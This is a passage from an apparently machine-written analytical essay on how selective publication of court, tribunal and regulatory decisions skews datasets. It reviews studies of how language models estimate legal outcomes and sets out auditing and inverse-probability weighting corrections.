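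The two batches included both kinds of refusal, but not in realistic proportions. At most 31% of the letters concerned products without approval, compared with 53% of the refused drugs in the study by Sacks and colleagues, and some of the pending applications could still succeed. The July batch's letters from before 2024 all concerned products that were later approved, and the September batch began in 2024. A model could wrongly learn from these dates that the FDA had only recently started to refuse drugs permanently. The combined set of Canadian refugee decisions has a similar flaw.

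Publication has been erratic since then. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned the FDA to involve companies more in the release of letters and to make sure it removed everything confidential. The agency stopped posting letters that month. On July 8 Fierce Biotech reported that the health department had confirmed it had "temporarily paused" the policy. Fierce Biotech also reported that the FDA posted 14 more letters on July 10, the oldest from April 23. IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, counted 458 letters in the database on August 13.

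The future of the releases was in doubt again by November 12, when Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA seemed to have halted them. Summit Therapeutics received a refusal for a lung cancer drug the next day, and Capricor Therapeutics received one a week later. By early December, Hobbs (2026) had drawn lessons from both refusals in *Watchdog Wednesday*. News of a refusal can therefore still become public, but companies may again be deciding how much of the FDA's reasoning to share.

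These interruptions matter to anyone using the database as training data, even if the FDA eventually posts every letter. A developer who downloaded it in June 2026 would have found no letters from the previous two months and might have mistaken the gap for a run of approvals. The legal basis for publishing the letters is also unsettled. The FDA has been working on a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is secret, and in April 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, asked Congress for explicit power to release information from the letters. Makary, who had championed the policy, has since left.

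### What the released letters reveal

The most useful letters show how the FDA applied a general standard to particular evidence. The law requires drug companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, but that phrase doesn't settle whether a company may have its scans reread after a disappointing result. PharmaVoice describes how this question arose with Orviglance, Ascelia Pharma's contrast drug, which is meant to make liver lesions easier to see on MRI scans. The first specialists to read the trial's images did not find the drug superior, so Ascelia had three new specialists read them under a new procedure. In its letter, the FDA objected that knowledge of the images and first results could have biased the new readers' training, and it did not accept the rereading as an adequate and well-controlled study.

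Ascelia had told the public only that the agency wanted more clinical data and product documentation. After the letter appeared, the company gave a fuller account and disputed the FDA's reasoning. It said the new readers had not known the earlier results and that it had discussed the procedure with the agency beforehand. A model trained on the letter alone would learn the FDA's objection as though nobody contested it, much as a Chinese criminal judgment presents the prosecution's version of events. Learning which practices are acceptable would require both the letter and the company's response.

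Other letters have also shown differences between the FDA's reasons and the companies' summaries. According to PharmaVoice, one revealed that the agency insisted on a placebo group in a trial of Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. Another differed from what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the FDA's refusal of its drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder.

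The letters reveal less about manufacturing because the FDA blacks out trade secrets, which are common in descriptions of factories and production methods. The published letter refusing Galderma's competitor to Botox disclosed little more than that inspectors had found deficiencies at a facility. Galderma's press release gave more detail, including a concern about the company's analytical methods. The letter refusing Rocket Pharmaceuticals' gene therapy Kresladi also concerned manufacturing, and BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* describes it as mostly redacted.

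The redactions are easy to overlook because a redacted letter still counts as published. PharmaVoice cites an analysis by the trade publication Pink Sheet, which found that only three of the 14 letters from July 2026 raised clinical issues, while most concerned product quality and facilities. If manufacturing letters are common but mostly blacked out, a model trained on the letters would see far more text about clinical faults than the number of letters implies. It could learn that the FDA refuses drugs over factory inspections without learning what a factory has to do to pass.

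The 14 letters are too few to show how common manufacturing refusals are. Sacks and colleagues found that 23 of 151 refused drugs (15%) had satisfactory safety and efficacy and failed only on manufacturing or labelling, whereas 79% of the July letters raised no clinical issue. The difference could be due to chance, a change in the FDA's practice since 2012, or the older study covering only new active ingredients.

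IntuitionLabs sorted the released letters by the legal grounds for refusal and by the categories that Sacks and colleagues used. Legal scholars have also examined the releases, and RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026) reports their advice to the FDA. Classifying the letters can show which objections the FDA raises most often when it refuses a drug, but not how often an objection leads to refusal, because that also depends on how many drugs the FDA approved despite the same weakness.

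Suppose the FDA criticizes a trial for measuring the wrong outcome in 40 refusal letters. If it approved another 160 drugs whose trials had the same fault, it refused one in five drugs with that fault. If it approved only 10, it refused four in five. A researcher could look for the approved drugs in the published approval reviews, a considerable advantage over the EU moderation log. The comparison would still need care, since a reviewer who recommends approval may describe a weakness more gently than one justifying a refusal. A model trained on both kinds of document could also learn to recognize the format, as with the two sources of Canadian decisions.

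European drug regulators already publish assessments of refused and withdrawn applications, and researchers there face the same problem. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a 2026 study, examined applications from 2021 to 2025 that had failed or been withdrawn (the CHMP is the committee that advises on approvals across the EU). Its sample included no successful applications, so it could not establish whether drugs for rare diseases, for example, fail more often than others or are just common among all applications. A few refused or withdrawn applications also had no published assessment.

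### Data protection: large fines and quiet settlements

The gap in European data protection records is the opposite of the FDA's old one. Authorities publicize their penalties against companies that misuse personal data, but many complaints are settled or closed without a published decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is an important example because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. According to its 2024 annual report, it received about 11,000 new cases from members of the public and concluded more than 10,000. The report also lists €652 million in fines, nearly all from three decisions: €310 million against LinkedIn, and €251 million and €91 million against Meta.

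For each of those three decisions, the Commission concluded more than 3,000 cases. That ratio is not the chance that a complaint leads to a fine, because large fines usually follow long inquiries, which can begin with a company's own report of a data breach, and many of the 11,000 cases may have involved no violation. But the news coverage and legal commentary that a model is trained on will be mostly about the fines. The model may then greatly overestimate the chance of a large penalty when someone asks what will happen if they complain that a shop ignored a request for their data.

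Irish law treats a complaint as withdrawn once the two sides have settled it, so there is no ruling on whether the company broke the law. The Commission chooses some settled complaints to describe in its annual reports. A developer could use the official totals to correct a model that overestimates how often complaints end in large fines, but the model would still have few examples of what companies usually agree to do when someone complains.

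## What tests of general-purpose language models show

General-purpose language models learn from statistics, statutes, textbooks and journalism as well as from decisions, so a skewed record of decisions doesn't necessarily skew what they learn. For example, a model trained on news coverage of Ireland's data protection fines may also have been trained on the annual report that counts the complaints. The direct test would be to ask a model how often people win a certain kind of case and compare its answer with a complete official count. No published study appears to have done this for court win rates, asylum grants, acquittals or content removals. Researchers have tested related questions, and some of their results are much more directly relevant than others.

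### Rates checked against official statistics

The closest existing test concerns the US population rather than courts. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answters with ten large datasets, which cover subjects such as income, diabetes and drug use and include FBI data on arrests by race and sex. In one of their two methods, they asked multiple-choice questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and either read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer or repeated the question many times and counted the answers. The models' answers matched the real distributions poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that models don't naturally absorb such statistics from text.

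This result is a reason to doubt that a model will have learned a tribunal's grant rate, but the test asked about one unnamed teenager, not about a rate. Wagner and Abend explained that a model should always name the likelier outcome to maximize its accuracy. A model that had learned that 30% of a group had used marijuana could therefore answer "no" every time and get the same score as a model that put the figure at zero. The test also doesn't trace the errors to gaps in the training text. The arrest figures describe who gets arrested, not how often an arrest leads to a conviction.

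*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two families of models on forecasting conflict and found that their behaviour correlated with how much media attention each conflict zone received. The paper interprets this as an effect of training data, but acknowledges that the cause can't be established without access to that data. Its measure of attention relies mainly on English-language outlets, so it may mismeasure attention to places that journalists cover mostly in Arabic, French or Swahili.

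A test that asks a model how often people win in court would have to specify which cases to count. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), which examines asylum decisions in US immigration courts, reports that judges granted asylum in 29.6% of the cases it covers and denied it in 10.3%. Applicants abandoned or withdrew another 23.9%, and the remaining 36.2% ended in some other way. The success rate is therefore about 30% of all cases but about 74% of those a judge granted or denied. If the question doesn't specify which group it means, a researcher could mark a correct answer as a serious error.

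### Training text and opinions about the Supreme Court

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) measured the political leaning of training text and tested whether models had the same leaning. It used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. The survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans per case whether they agreed with the Court's position. Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court.

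To measure the leaning of the text, the researchers searched five public collections for documents containing keywords for each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. The language model Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was the collection's score for that case. In Dolma, the collection used to train the OLMo models, the search produced between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. One was an article about Barack Obama's record on gun control. A human annotator rated 60 of the documents and mostly ranked them in a similar order to Llama (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

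Across the 32 cases, the answers of the two OLMo models correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the people surveyed, whether Democrats, Republicans or the whole sample. The answers of both OLMo models and GPT-4o matched the text significantly more closely than they matched these groups. However, Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training text and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the text collections.

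This is fairly direct evidence that models can share the leaning of text that doesn't represent the population, but weaker evidence that the text caused their leaning. Only the OLMo models are known to have trained on exactly the collection that Xu and colleagues examined. GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma, so a match with Dolma doesn't identify the source of a model's leaning. Three of the five collections lean much the same way, and a model trained on almost any large sample of the English-language web might match them.

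The study used Llama 3 70B both as one of the eight models tested and as the judge of the documents. If its own leanings affected its judgments, and the other models share those leanings, part of the correlation is an artefact. The study also does not rule out an effect of later training. Xu and colleagues found no correlation with two datasets used to turn OLMo into an assistant, but one had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

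The survey questions also concern what the law should be. A model could learn the web's opinion of a gun control ruling and still accurately estimate how often people win gun cases.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on harder legal questions, drawn from 500 published US appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to change the names and summarize the facts and the best arguments for each side. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, were then asked which side should win. Their answers matched the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, but matched one another 70% to 79% of the time.

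The models agreed with each other more than the roughly half of the time expected if they had been guessing independently, so something made them favor the same side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the cause could be similar training text and methods, or that o1's summaries made one side look stronger. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The agreement is at most weak evidence of a shared source, and it comes entirely from disputes that divided the judges.

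### Judges who departed from the rule

In two experiments, legal scholar Eric Posner and researcher Shivam Saran compared models with judges who decided the same invented cases. The experiments don't depend on which decisions a court chose to publish, so they can show directly where judges depart from the stated norm and whether models do the same.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges heard a general's appeal against his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that did, which favoured reversing it. The general was described either as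 remorseful and having later worked for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and having mocked the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times.

The differences that Posner and Saran report between the groups imply these figures:

| Share who upheld the conviction | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
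|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours upholding | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent favours reversing | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

GPT-4o followed precedent, though less closely than the students did, and the defendant's character did not significantly affect its decisions. The judges responded to his character rather than to precedent. They seemed to do the opposite of what precedent suggested, but this is probably noise, since only about eight judges decided each version. The effect of sympathy was statistically significant, yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A model that learned how judges decide from reasons like these would therefore not learn that sympathy affects them.

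Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it still showed no sympathy effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks morality and policy influence judges as well as rules do. It still upheld the sympathetic general's conviction and gave policy reasons. When it took the role of a scholar assessing the trial court's decision, the general's character did make a difference, but according to the paper, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges did.

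In the prompt most relevant to the applied norm, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. These estimates of about 70% were close to the real overall rate of roughly three-quarters, although Posner and Saran consider them meaningless because they hardly vary. GPT-4o failed to identify which facts mattered to the judges. It predicted that 72% would uphold the sympathetic general's conviction when precedent favoured doing so, but only 40% did.

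Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have relied on the fact that appeals courts usually uphold decisions. If so, it had learned a base rate from text and applied it sensibly. But one prediction about one unusual case is weak evidence, and the match may be a coincidence.

The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had previously given to 61 federal judges. A woman had been badly injured in a friend's car. Nebraska law entitled her to $750,000 for pain and similar harms, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Judges told they were sitting in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Those told they were in South Dakota had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.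 For the purposes of the experiment, that was the state where both people had lived.

The judges picked the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party this time, but they seem to have disliked the cap. The law required it in 46% of their cases, and they applied it in 31%. If judges in real cases share this reluctance, it is part of the norm they apply, although no choice-of-law rule mentions it.

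The 52% figure probably exaggerates how far the judges departed from the law. South Dakota's test is flexible, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who applied the law of the accident state under it was necessarily wrong. They estimate from a regression that judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's looser standard about 45% of the time, averaged across the versions of the case. Some judges may also have misread where the woman lived.

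Other models varied widely in the same test:

| Model | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

### Did the models learn the official story?

Posner and Saran suspect that models have absorbed an "official story" from their training text. Judges write opinions as though the rules dictated the result, and many textbooks and news reports describe their work the same way. A model trained on this text would learn the stated norms thoroughly but almost nothing about the norms judges actually apply. This explanation fits the judges' silence about sympathy and GPT-4o's resemblance to the students, who also know judging mainly from books. If this explanation is right, publishing every decision would not solve the problem, because the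 opinions would still omit the real reasons.

But GPT-5's answers in these experiments don't show that it expects real judges to follow the law. The researchers cast it as a judge and gave it the relevant law, so it could find the correct state from the documents alone, whatever it had learned about how real judges behave.

Later training is another possible cause. Companies train models to follow instructions and respect rules, and Posner and Saran suggest that developers may have built in a "rule-of-law guardrail". If so, a model might follow the rules less strictly when it isn't playing a judge. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o's answers became sensitive to the general's character when it played a scholar, but not when it played a subject in a social science experiment.

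Differences in ability explain the results in the table above better than the official story does. The models probably learned from broadly similar text, yet their compliance ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people had lived, even when Wyoming's rule plainly required the other one. This looks like a legal mistake rather than a more worldly view of judging. Some of the weaker models, including both versions of Llama 4, also avoided the cap much as the judges did. Posner and Saran think these models may have learned the idea that caps are unjust from their training text. That is plausible, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, but it would mean that models learn some departures from the rules from that text, as well as the rules.

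The paper offers a different explanation for GPT-4o's indifference to the general's character. GPT-4o saw only summaries of the longest documents, and these may have left out the cues. But the paper's description of the design counts against this, because the details about his character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

A better test would compare one model before and after the training that makes it an assistant. Researchers could ask both versions to decide the case and to predict what real judges would do. If the earlier version's predictions already overestimated how closely judges follow the rules, the error probably came from the text it was trained on, and if only the later version's did, it probably came from the assistant training. Posner and Saran tested only finished models, so the official story remains a reasonable hypothesis, with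 little evidence to distinguish it from other explanations.

### Cues that judges write after the outcome

The same written reasons can make the difference between winning and losing claims look clearer than it was. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments. Its models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result. Language models had written both texts from the final judgments. The summaries were meant to leave out statements of the outcome, but annotators still found clues to it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

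The best model had an average F1 of 0.62 across the three outcomes, while legal experts who saw the same texts scored about 0.51. To find out how much of this performance came from hindsight, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek, a language model, review the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their models used. It picked out 200 that might reveal the result, including "claimant failed to".

| What the model could use | Average F1 |
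|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, but no suspect phrases in the test | 0.609 |
| No suspect phrases in training or the test | 0.616 |

A model given only the suspect phrases scored almost as high as the full model and higher than the experts. Always answering "lost" would score only about 0.2. However, the model trained without those phrases also did almost as well as the full model, so it had other information to use.

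It is hard to tell which phrases give the result away, so it is unclear how much of that information was legitimate. A law professor and a doctoral candidate who checked 30 phrases agreed on 73% of them, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. One suspect phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", sounds like the name of a type of claim, which a worker could use before any ruling. The score for suspect phrases alone may therefore include some legitimate prediction, and the model trained without them may still have relied on clues that DeepSeek missed. Watson and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, in which predictions became less accurate when models were trained on documents from before the judgment, though those documents may also have lacked some relevant facts.

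This is good evidence that models exploit hindsight in official texts, but the main results come from small, specialised classifiers. DeepSeek also did the prediction task directly, scoring 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. The study didn't compare published cases with unpublished ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of selective publication. It does suggest that a general-purpose model tested on published judgments can appear to have learned a tribunal's standards when it has only recognised how judges write about losing parties.

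### What more captions did not supply

Kamath and colleagues provide the best test of whether a large enough model, trained on enough text, will work out what the published record omits, though their study concerns images. They looked at four things that people rarely mention in captions: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after the scene. They estimated that, of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images, only about 0.1% really describe relative position and about 0.1% an absence.

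They then tested how well 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION, could choose the right caption for an image. The versions differed in size and amount of training data. Larger models with more data did no better on position or time, and only very slightly better on absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages to the training data didn't help overall either.

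Asking people for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard dataset, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned time. When the instructions asked for this information, 52% and 44% did.

They also trained two copies of a model, LLaVA-1.5, on about 26,000 further examples each. The copy trained on 39% counting examples got 54.4% of counting questions right, and the copy trained on 7% got 50.7%. Because both copies received the same amount of data, this is close to the comparison needed to show that a gap in training data causes an error. But the difference is about 19 of 507 images, and counting examples may teach a model how to answer such questions, not only how to count.

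Some commercial models did far better than OpenCLIP. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% of the questions about position right, although the best score on absence was only 65%. The commercial models' developers don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size or carefully chosen examples made the difference.

The result applies only partly to law. The legal problem is harder in one way, because the cats are still in the picture when a caption omits their number, but a model has nothing to examine when a tribunal never writes up a grant. It is easier in another way, because an annual report can state the grant rate in a single sentence, and a language model can learn from it. OpenCLIP also learns by matching whole captions to images, so it can ignore the word "not" whenever the rest of the caption is enough to find the match. A language model has to predict every word, so it can't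 ignore "not" as easily. The study is good evidence that more of the same material doesn't necessarily fill a gap, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error would be for a tribunal.

### The missing experiment

To show that selective publication misleads a model, researchers would need to train copies of it that differ only in which decisions are in their training data. The closest existing result comes from CaseLaw, the moderation system whose accuracy fell when its builders made its library of past cases unbalanced. But CaseLaw looks up cases when it needs them, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on a skewed record.

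The experiment would start with a body that wrote up all its decisions. The researchers would release only some of them, using a rule they chose, such as 1% of grants and 10% of refusals. They would then train one copy of a model on the full set, one on the released part, and one on a random sample the same size as the released part. They need the random sample because the released part is much smaller than the full set, and a model might do worse simply because it had less training text. They should also match the total length of text in the sample and the released part, since bodies often explain refusals at greater length than grants.

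The hypothetical tribunal and regulator from earlier show what tests should look for. If models copied their training data exactly, one trained on a random sample of the records would estimate a grant rate of 60% and a median fine of $1,000, while one trained on the released records would estimate 13% and $50,000. Both would give the same estimate of how much a supporting document improves a claimant's odds.

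A real model would probably land somewhere in between, because it also brings general knowledge about tribunals. Write O<sub>rel</sub> for the odds of a grant according to the copy trained on the released part, and O<sub>ran</sub> for the odds according to the copy trained on the random sample. The share of the skew that the model has inherited is then

$$b = \frac{\log O_{rel} - \log O_{ran}}{\log (p_G / p_R)}$$

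where p<sub>G</sub> and p<sub>R</sub> are the publication rates for grants and refusals. A value of 1 means that the model has taken on the whole skew, and 0 means that it has taken on none. Suppose the random-sample copy estimates that 60% of claims succeed and the other copy estimates 35%. The odds are 1.5 and 0.54, the ratio of publication rates is 0.1, and b is about 0.44.

The researchers could repeat this with milder and more extreme publication rules to see whether b stays the same. They would also need a version that released no grants. The formula doesn't work there, but they could ask the model whether anyone ever wins, and on what facts. They should ask the model to state the grant rate, predict individual cases, and complete unfinished decisions, because these methods can give different answers. The test cases must include unreleased decisions, or a model that had learned only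 from the released ones would look better than it is. Repeating the questions after assistant training would show whether that training reduces the skew or only makes the model less likely to state a rate.

The main obstacle is finding a suitable body, since most of those described so far never wrote up the decisions they didn't publish. The Reddit data could serve for a first attempt because it contains both removed comments and comments that moderators left up, although it contains no written reasons. An existing model may already have been trained on the hidden decisions or reports about them, so the researchers would need to use decisions made after its training ended or train a small model from scratch. Xu and colleagues note that controlled studies of bias have mostly given existing models further training, and that repeating the initial training is expensive.

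Anyone with access to a commercial model could first run a much simpler test by asking it what share of refugee claims from Turkey and Mexico Canada's tribunal granted in 2020. The official rates are 96% and 40%, whereas published decisions with the skew estimated earlier would suggest 33% and 1%. The test uses rates for single countries and years because a model is less likely to have memorized them than the national figure. Answers near 33% and 1% would show that the model underestimates these rates, but wouldn't prove that published decisions are the cause, because news coverage could have the same effect.

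## Auditing a record and correcting for what is missing

If a model gives one third as the success rate for Turkish refugee claims in Canada, anyone can correct the figure from an official table. Most of the other records are harder to check because the official counts either leave out the relevant outcome or don't exist.

| Record | What is mostly missing | Which way it leans | Official totals | What people have tried |
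|---|---|---|---|---|
| US district courts | Settlements and other cases without an opinion | Towards contested cases | Yes | Reading samples of court files |
| US appeals courts | Rulings labelled "judgments" or given without reasons | Away from prisoners, immigrants and people without lawyers | Yes, by circuit | Searching one circuit's dockets |
| Canadian refugee claims, first decisions | Nearly all grants | Towards refusal | Yes, by country and year | Adding 927 grants |
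| Chinese criminal judgments | Acquittals, and most judgments for some crimes | Towards guilt | National totals, but few for single courts | Invented acquittals, prompts and edits to models |
| EU log of platform restrictions | Every post left up | Towards restriction | No | Comparing the log with platforms' reports |
| US drug refusals | Until September 2025, most refusals that never led to approval | Towards faults that companies can fix | Only in studies with inside access | Releasing letters, with interruptions |
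| Irish data protection complaints | Settled complaints | Towards large fines | Yes | Describing a few settlements each year |

In most of these cases, someone wrote the document for a reader with a particular need, such as a claimant who might appeal, a user whose post had disappeared or a later court looking for a precedent. Nobody had to make sure that the documents together gave a fair picture. The direction of the bias depends on who needed the reasons, so it isn't safe to assume that published records are generally too harsh or too lenient. Canada's decisions make winning look rarer than it is, while opinions in US job-discrimination suits seem to make it look more common.

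The biggest difference is between outcomes that are rarely published and outcomes that are missing altogether. An analyst with 220 Canadian grants can see what a grant looks like and use official totals to estimate how many others each one represents. The EU log contains no posts that platforms left up, so the analyst has no examples to scale up. CAIL2018 is unusual because its lack of acquittals is probably due mainly to its builders' choices.

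### How to audit a record

A *corpus audit* compares a text collection with independent counts of the cases it comes from. It has five steps:

1. Define the full set of decisions. The auditor chooses a period, a unit (such as a claim, a person or a motion) and a list of outcomes that includes settlement and withdrawal. A family of four can count as one refugee claim or four.
2. Find the full count, usually in annual reports or through a request for statistics. Where a court publishes no caseload, gaps in its case numbers can give an estimate of the total, though not of the outcomes.
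3. Match the published items to that count, by docket number if possible, after removing duplicates, translations and procedural orders. Comparing totals is not enough, because a surplus from one court can hide a gap in another, as it did in Lexis's collection of US appeals.
4. Divide the matched items by the full count to get a publication rate for each outcome in each court and year.
5. Record the results with the dataset, including the rule that decided what came out, the outcomes with no examples and the date of download. The date matters because documents can later disappear, as they did in China.

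The fourth step is difficult if official statistics don't separate the outcomes. An auditor may then have to read a sample of case files. Suppose a random sample contains 300 grants, and the tribunal published three of them. The estimated publication rate is 1%, but a sample of this size is compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Each published grant could therefore stand for as few as 35 grants or as many as 480.

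US death certificates show how an audit can lead to a correction. Freilich explains that whoever fills in a certificate often has to guess the dead person's race. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that certificates listed almost half of self-identified Native Americans as white. To estimate the undercount, it links the certificates to sources in which people described themselves, such as birth records and tribal registries. If half of a group's deaths are mislabeled, the recorded number needs to be roughly doubled.

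The error here is a wrong label instead of a missing document, but a tribunal's record needs the same kind of independent source. The fifth step matters because, as Freilich notes, news outlets often report the unadjusted figures even though a correction exists. Freilich suggests that agencies describe their data in plain language, including disclosure thresholds, what the data leaves out and perhaps some summary statistics. For the hypothetical tribunal, one sentence would be enough: "We publish 1% of grants and 10% of refusals."

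### Weighting by the inverse of the publication rate

With those two rates, an analyst can weight each published decision by the number of decisions it represents. The weight is 1 divided by the publication rate, so each grant counts as 100 and each refusal as 10. The 60 published grants and 400 published refusals then give the true grant rate:

$$\frac{60 \times 100}{60 \times 100 + 400 \times 10} = \frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} = 60\%$$

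A developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying the penalty for each prediction by the record's weight. In the earlier example of a model learning whether "refused" or "granted" comes next, the total penalty becomes −4,000 log q − 6,000 log(1 − q). This is smallest when the model gives "refused" a probability of 40%, compared with 87% without weights. Showing the model each grant ten times as often as each refusal has a similar effect, but the model may then memorize the 60 grants. The developer also has to allow for any difference in length between grants and refusals.

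Multiplying a trained classifier's odds of a grant by 10, the ratio of the two publication rates, is enough to correct it. This turns the published grant rates of 47% for claims with a supporting document and 2% for claims without one into the true rates of 90% and 15%.

Weighting adds no information about the overall grant rate beyond the official statistics, because the analyst needed the official totals to calculate the weights. It helps with questions that the statistics don't cover. For example, an annual report may give the number of grants but not how many successful claimants had a document. The published decisions contain that information, and the weights adjust the counts to reflect the official totals.

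This works only if the analyst calculates the weights for the right groups. Suppose the tribunal has two offices that each decide 5,000 claims, and that the analyst knows only the overall publication rates:

| | All grants | All refusals | Published grants | Published refusals | True grant rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
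| South office | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 300 | 40% | 63% |
| Both | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 400 | 60% | 60% |

The overall estimate is exactly right, but the analyst would wrongly tell claimants that they have a better chance in the south, where they are half as likely to win. Using separate weights for each office would fix this. Splitting the data further, by year and type of claim, removes more errors of this kind but leaves fewer published cases in each group.

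A more basic problem with small groups is that a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. In the earlier example, six published grants represented all 600 people who won without a document. If the tribunal had happened to publish three, the estimated success rate without a document would have been 8%, and with nine it would have been 21%. By a common rule of thumb, the 460 weighted decisions are about as informative as 156 decisions picked at random.

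The Chicago job-discrimination study had this problem. Each sampled case without an opinion stood for about 33 others like it, and only one of these sampled cases was a trial win for the plaintiff. It accounted for about a third of the trial wins in the weighted estimate. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to make their results more stable, but this brings back some of the bias. Capping the tribunal's weights at 50 would give a grant rate of 43%.

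Weighting also requires the published grants to resemble the unpublished ones. If the tribunal published only grants to people with documents, a weight of 100 would count each of those cases 100 times and still leave out everyone who won without documents.

### Bounds for a missing category

No weight exists for a category that never appears, since its publication rate is zero and nobody can divide by zero. The analyst can still work out which grant rates are possible. Suppose the tribunal decides N claims and publishes a grants and b refusals. There are at least a grants. There are at most N − b, because every decision except the published refusals could be a grant. Therefore

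$$\frac{a}{N} \leq \text{grant rate} \leq \frac{N - b}{N}$$

If the tribunal decides 10,000 claims and publishes 400 refusals and no grants, the outcomes of the other 9,600 claims are unknown. The grant rate could be anywhere from 0% to 96%.

These are worst-case bounds, and the distance between them always equals the unpublished share of decisions. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a French working group's report on open court data, German courts leave an estimated 99% of their decisions unpublished. An analyst who knew only the outcomes of the published 1% would have bounds 99 percentage points apart.

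Other facts can narrow the possible range of the grant rate. If the tribunal decided 10,000 claims and its annual report shows that 2,500 refused claimants appealed, it refused at least 2,500 claims, so the grant rate can't exceed 75%. If lawyers can document 300 wins, the rate can't be below 3%. Facts like these are often easier to get than the decisions themselves.

The 60 published grants in the original example hardly improve the worst-case bounds, which run from 0.6% to 96%. But they make a rough idea of the publication rates useful. If the analyst is confident that the tribunal was between 1 and 20 times as likely to publish a refusal as a grant, the grant rate must be between 13% and 75%. The same assumption doesn't help when there are no published grants, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero.

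Even the first inequality cannot be evaluated for the EU log, because nobody outside the platforms knows N, the number of posts the platforms could have restricted.

Another approach is to model how cases leave the record, as Hylton and Kim did for Louisiana's appeals. Their work shows how much the conclusions can depend on the model. Suppose each side would spend $10,000 on a trial and another $10,000 on an appeal, and their estimates of the plaintiff's chance on appeal differ by 20 percentage points. If the two sides consider only the stage they are in, an appeal is worth fighting when the claim exceeds $20,000/0.2, or $100,000. If they look ahead from the start, they weigh the costs of both stages, which raises the threshold to $200,000. An analyst would therefore draw different conclusions from the same appellate opinions about which claims had settled, depending on how far ahead the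 model assumes the two sides look.

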